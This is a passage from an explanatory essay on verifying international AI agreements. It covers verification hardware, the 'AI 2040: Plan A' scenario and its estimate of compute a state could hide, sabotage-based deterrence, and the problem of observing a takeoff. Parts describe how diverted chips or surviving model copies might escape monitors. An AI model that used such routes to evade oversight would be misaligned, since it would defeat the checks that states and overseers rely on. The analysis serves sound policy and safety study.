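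Harack and colleagues think satellites and spies can show the broad outlines of another country's investment in compute and power, but are not enough because they cannot reliably show what the computers are doing. The agreement closest to a takeoff alarm would have states prepare to detect and respond to AI emergencies together. Harack and colleagues rate it unverifiable today and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of effort. If that effort had begun when they published, it would finish in 2030, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median date for automated AI research.

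This optimism conflicts with Vaynman and Volpe's theory less than it seems to. Both sides accept that AI is hard to inspect and that ordinary inspections would reveal too much. Baker and Harack and colleagues think that new hardware could confirm compliance while keeping everything else private, which would move AI out of the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that states would accept even a seemingly limited look at their algorithms. Working devices would help settle the technical part of this disagreement, but governments would still have to trust them inside buildings that also hold military secrets. The nuclear record gives little guidance on that trust because nuclear plants held few secrets unrelated to nuclear work.

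### Plan A and its hidden one percent

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how such an agreement might work. Kokotajlo co-wrote it. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both countries can audit. They then let AI progress continue at a limited pace. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

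The plan includes an estimate of how much compute China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent confidence interval), assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States enforces the deal competently.

One percent of the world's AI compute is still a lot. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The estimated world total in early 2026 was closer to 20 million, which would make the range 20,000 to 280,000. Even 20,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five months. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train.

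The AI Futures Project argues that a hidden project would still be slow. In its scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5 percent of the compute the rest of the world uses for AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

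That calculation depends on algorithms improving slowly. Plan A would make AI research public so that outsiders could check its safety, but a hidden project could then use every published idea. The plan is therefore to raise capabilities mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that researchers might well publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. That fits the evidence on past innovations, but a single exception could defeat the plan.

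Adding chips creates a different danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040 while software progress was on hold. If the deal then collapsed, a software loop would start with far more hardware and run much faster, leaving less time for any warning. Kokotajlo answers that the countries should arrange to destroy the newer data centers if the deal breaks down. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The arrangement would probably work only if both countries could be sure of carrying it out quickly in a crisis.

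Other critics find the plan more convincing about chips than about politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but lacks procedures for deciding what to do next. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would be least likely to accept. The plan's authors themselves put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

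The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is useful for judging a future agreement, but it does not measure what outsiders can detect now, because it assumes that inspectors have already accounted for nearly all the world's chips. Today inspectors have no right to enter the data centers that hold most of those chips, and a software loop could begin in any of the largest data centers without anyone hiding a chip.

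### Can threats of sabotage replace inspections?

Rivals might also try to prevent a takeoff without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centers. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

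Unlike a nuclear attack, the start of a takeoff could go unnoticed. For a threat of attack to be credible, rivals would have to know which project was close to a decisive advantage and find out early enough to stop it. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the deterrence strategy assumes, partly because a state that watches hardware could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The evidence on software loops supports his objection. Rivals can find the largest data centers they might attack, but they have little way of telling from outside when an attack would be justified.

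Supporters can reply that a moderate chance of detection can be enough to deter cheating, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have imperfect security, so foreign intelligence services may see much more than the public does. But companies are trying to improve their security to keep rivals from stealing their models, and better security would also leave those rivals less sure of what the companies are doing. A government that can no longer see into a project might assume the worst about it, as American analysts did about Iraq after inspectors left in 1998.

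Uncertainty about the trigger also makes false alarms more dangerous. If rivals reacted to the size of a data center, they could attack one that mostly served customers. If they waited for proof of a takeoff, they might act too late. Relying on reports from inside the company might let a single fabricator like Curveball start a war.

Sabotage can also destroy the evidence that monitors depend on, as it did in Iran, where inspectors lost track of the highly enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. Monitors could similarly lose track of an AI model if a data center were destroyed but copies of the model survived elsewhere, since the model's owners would have a strong reason to move them somewhere harder to find.
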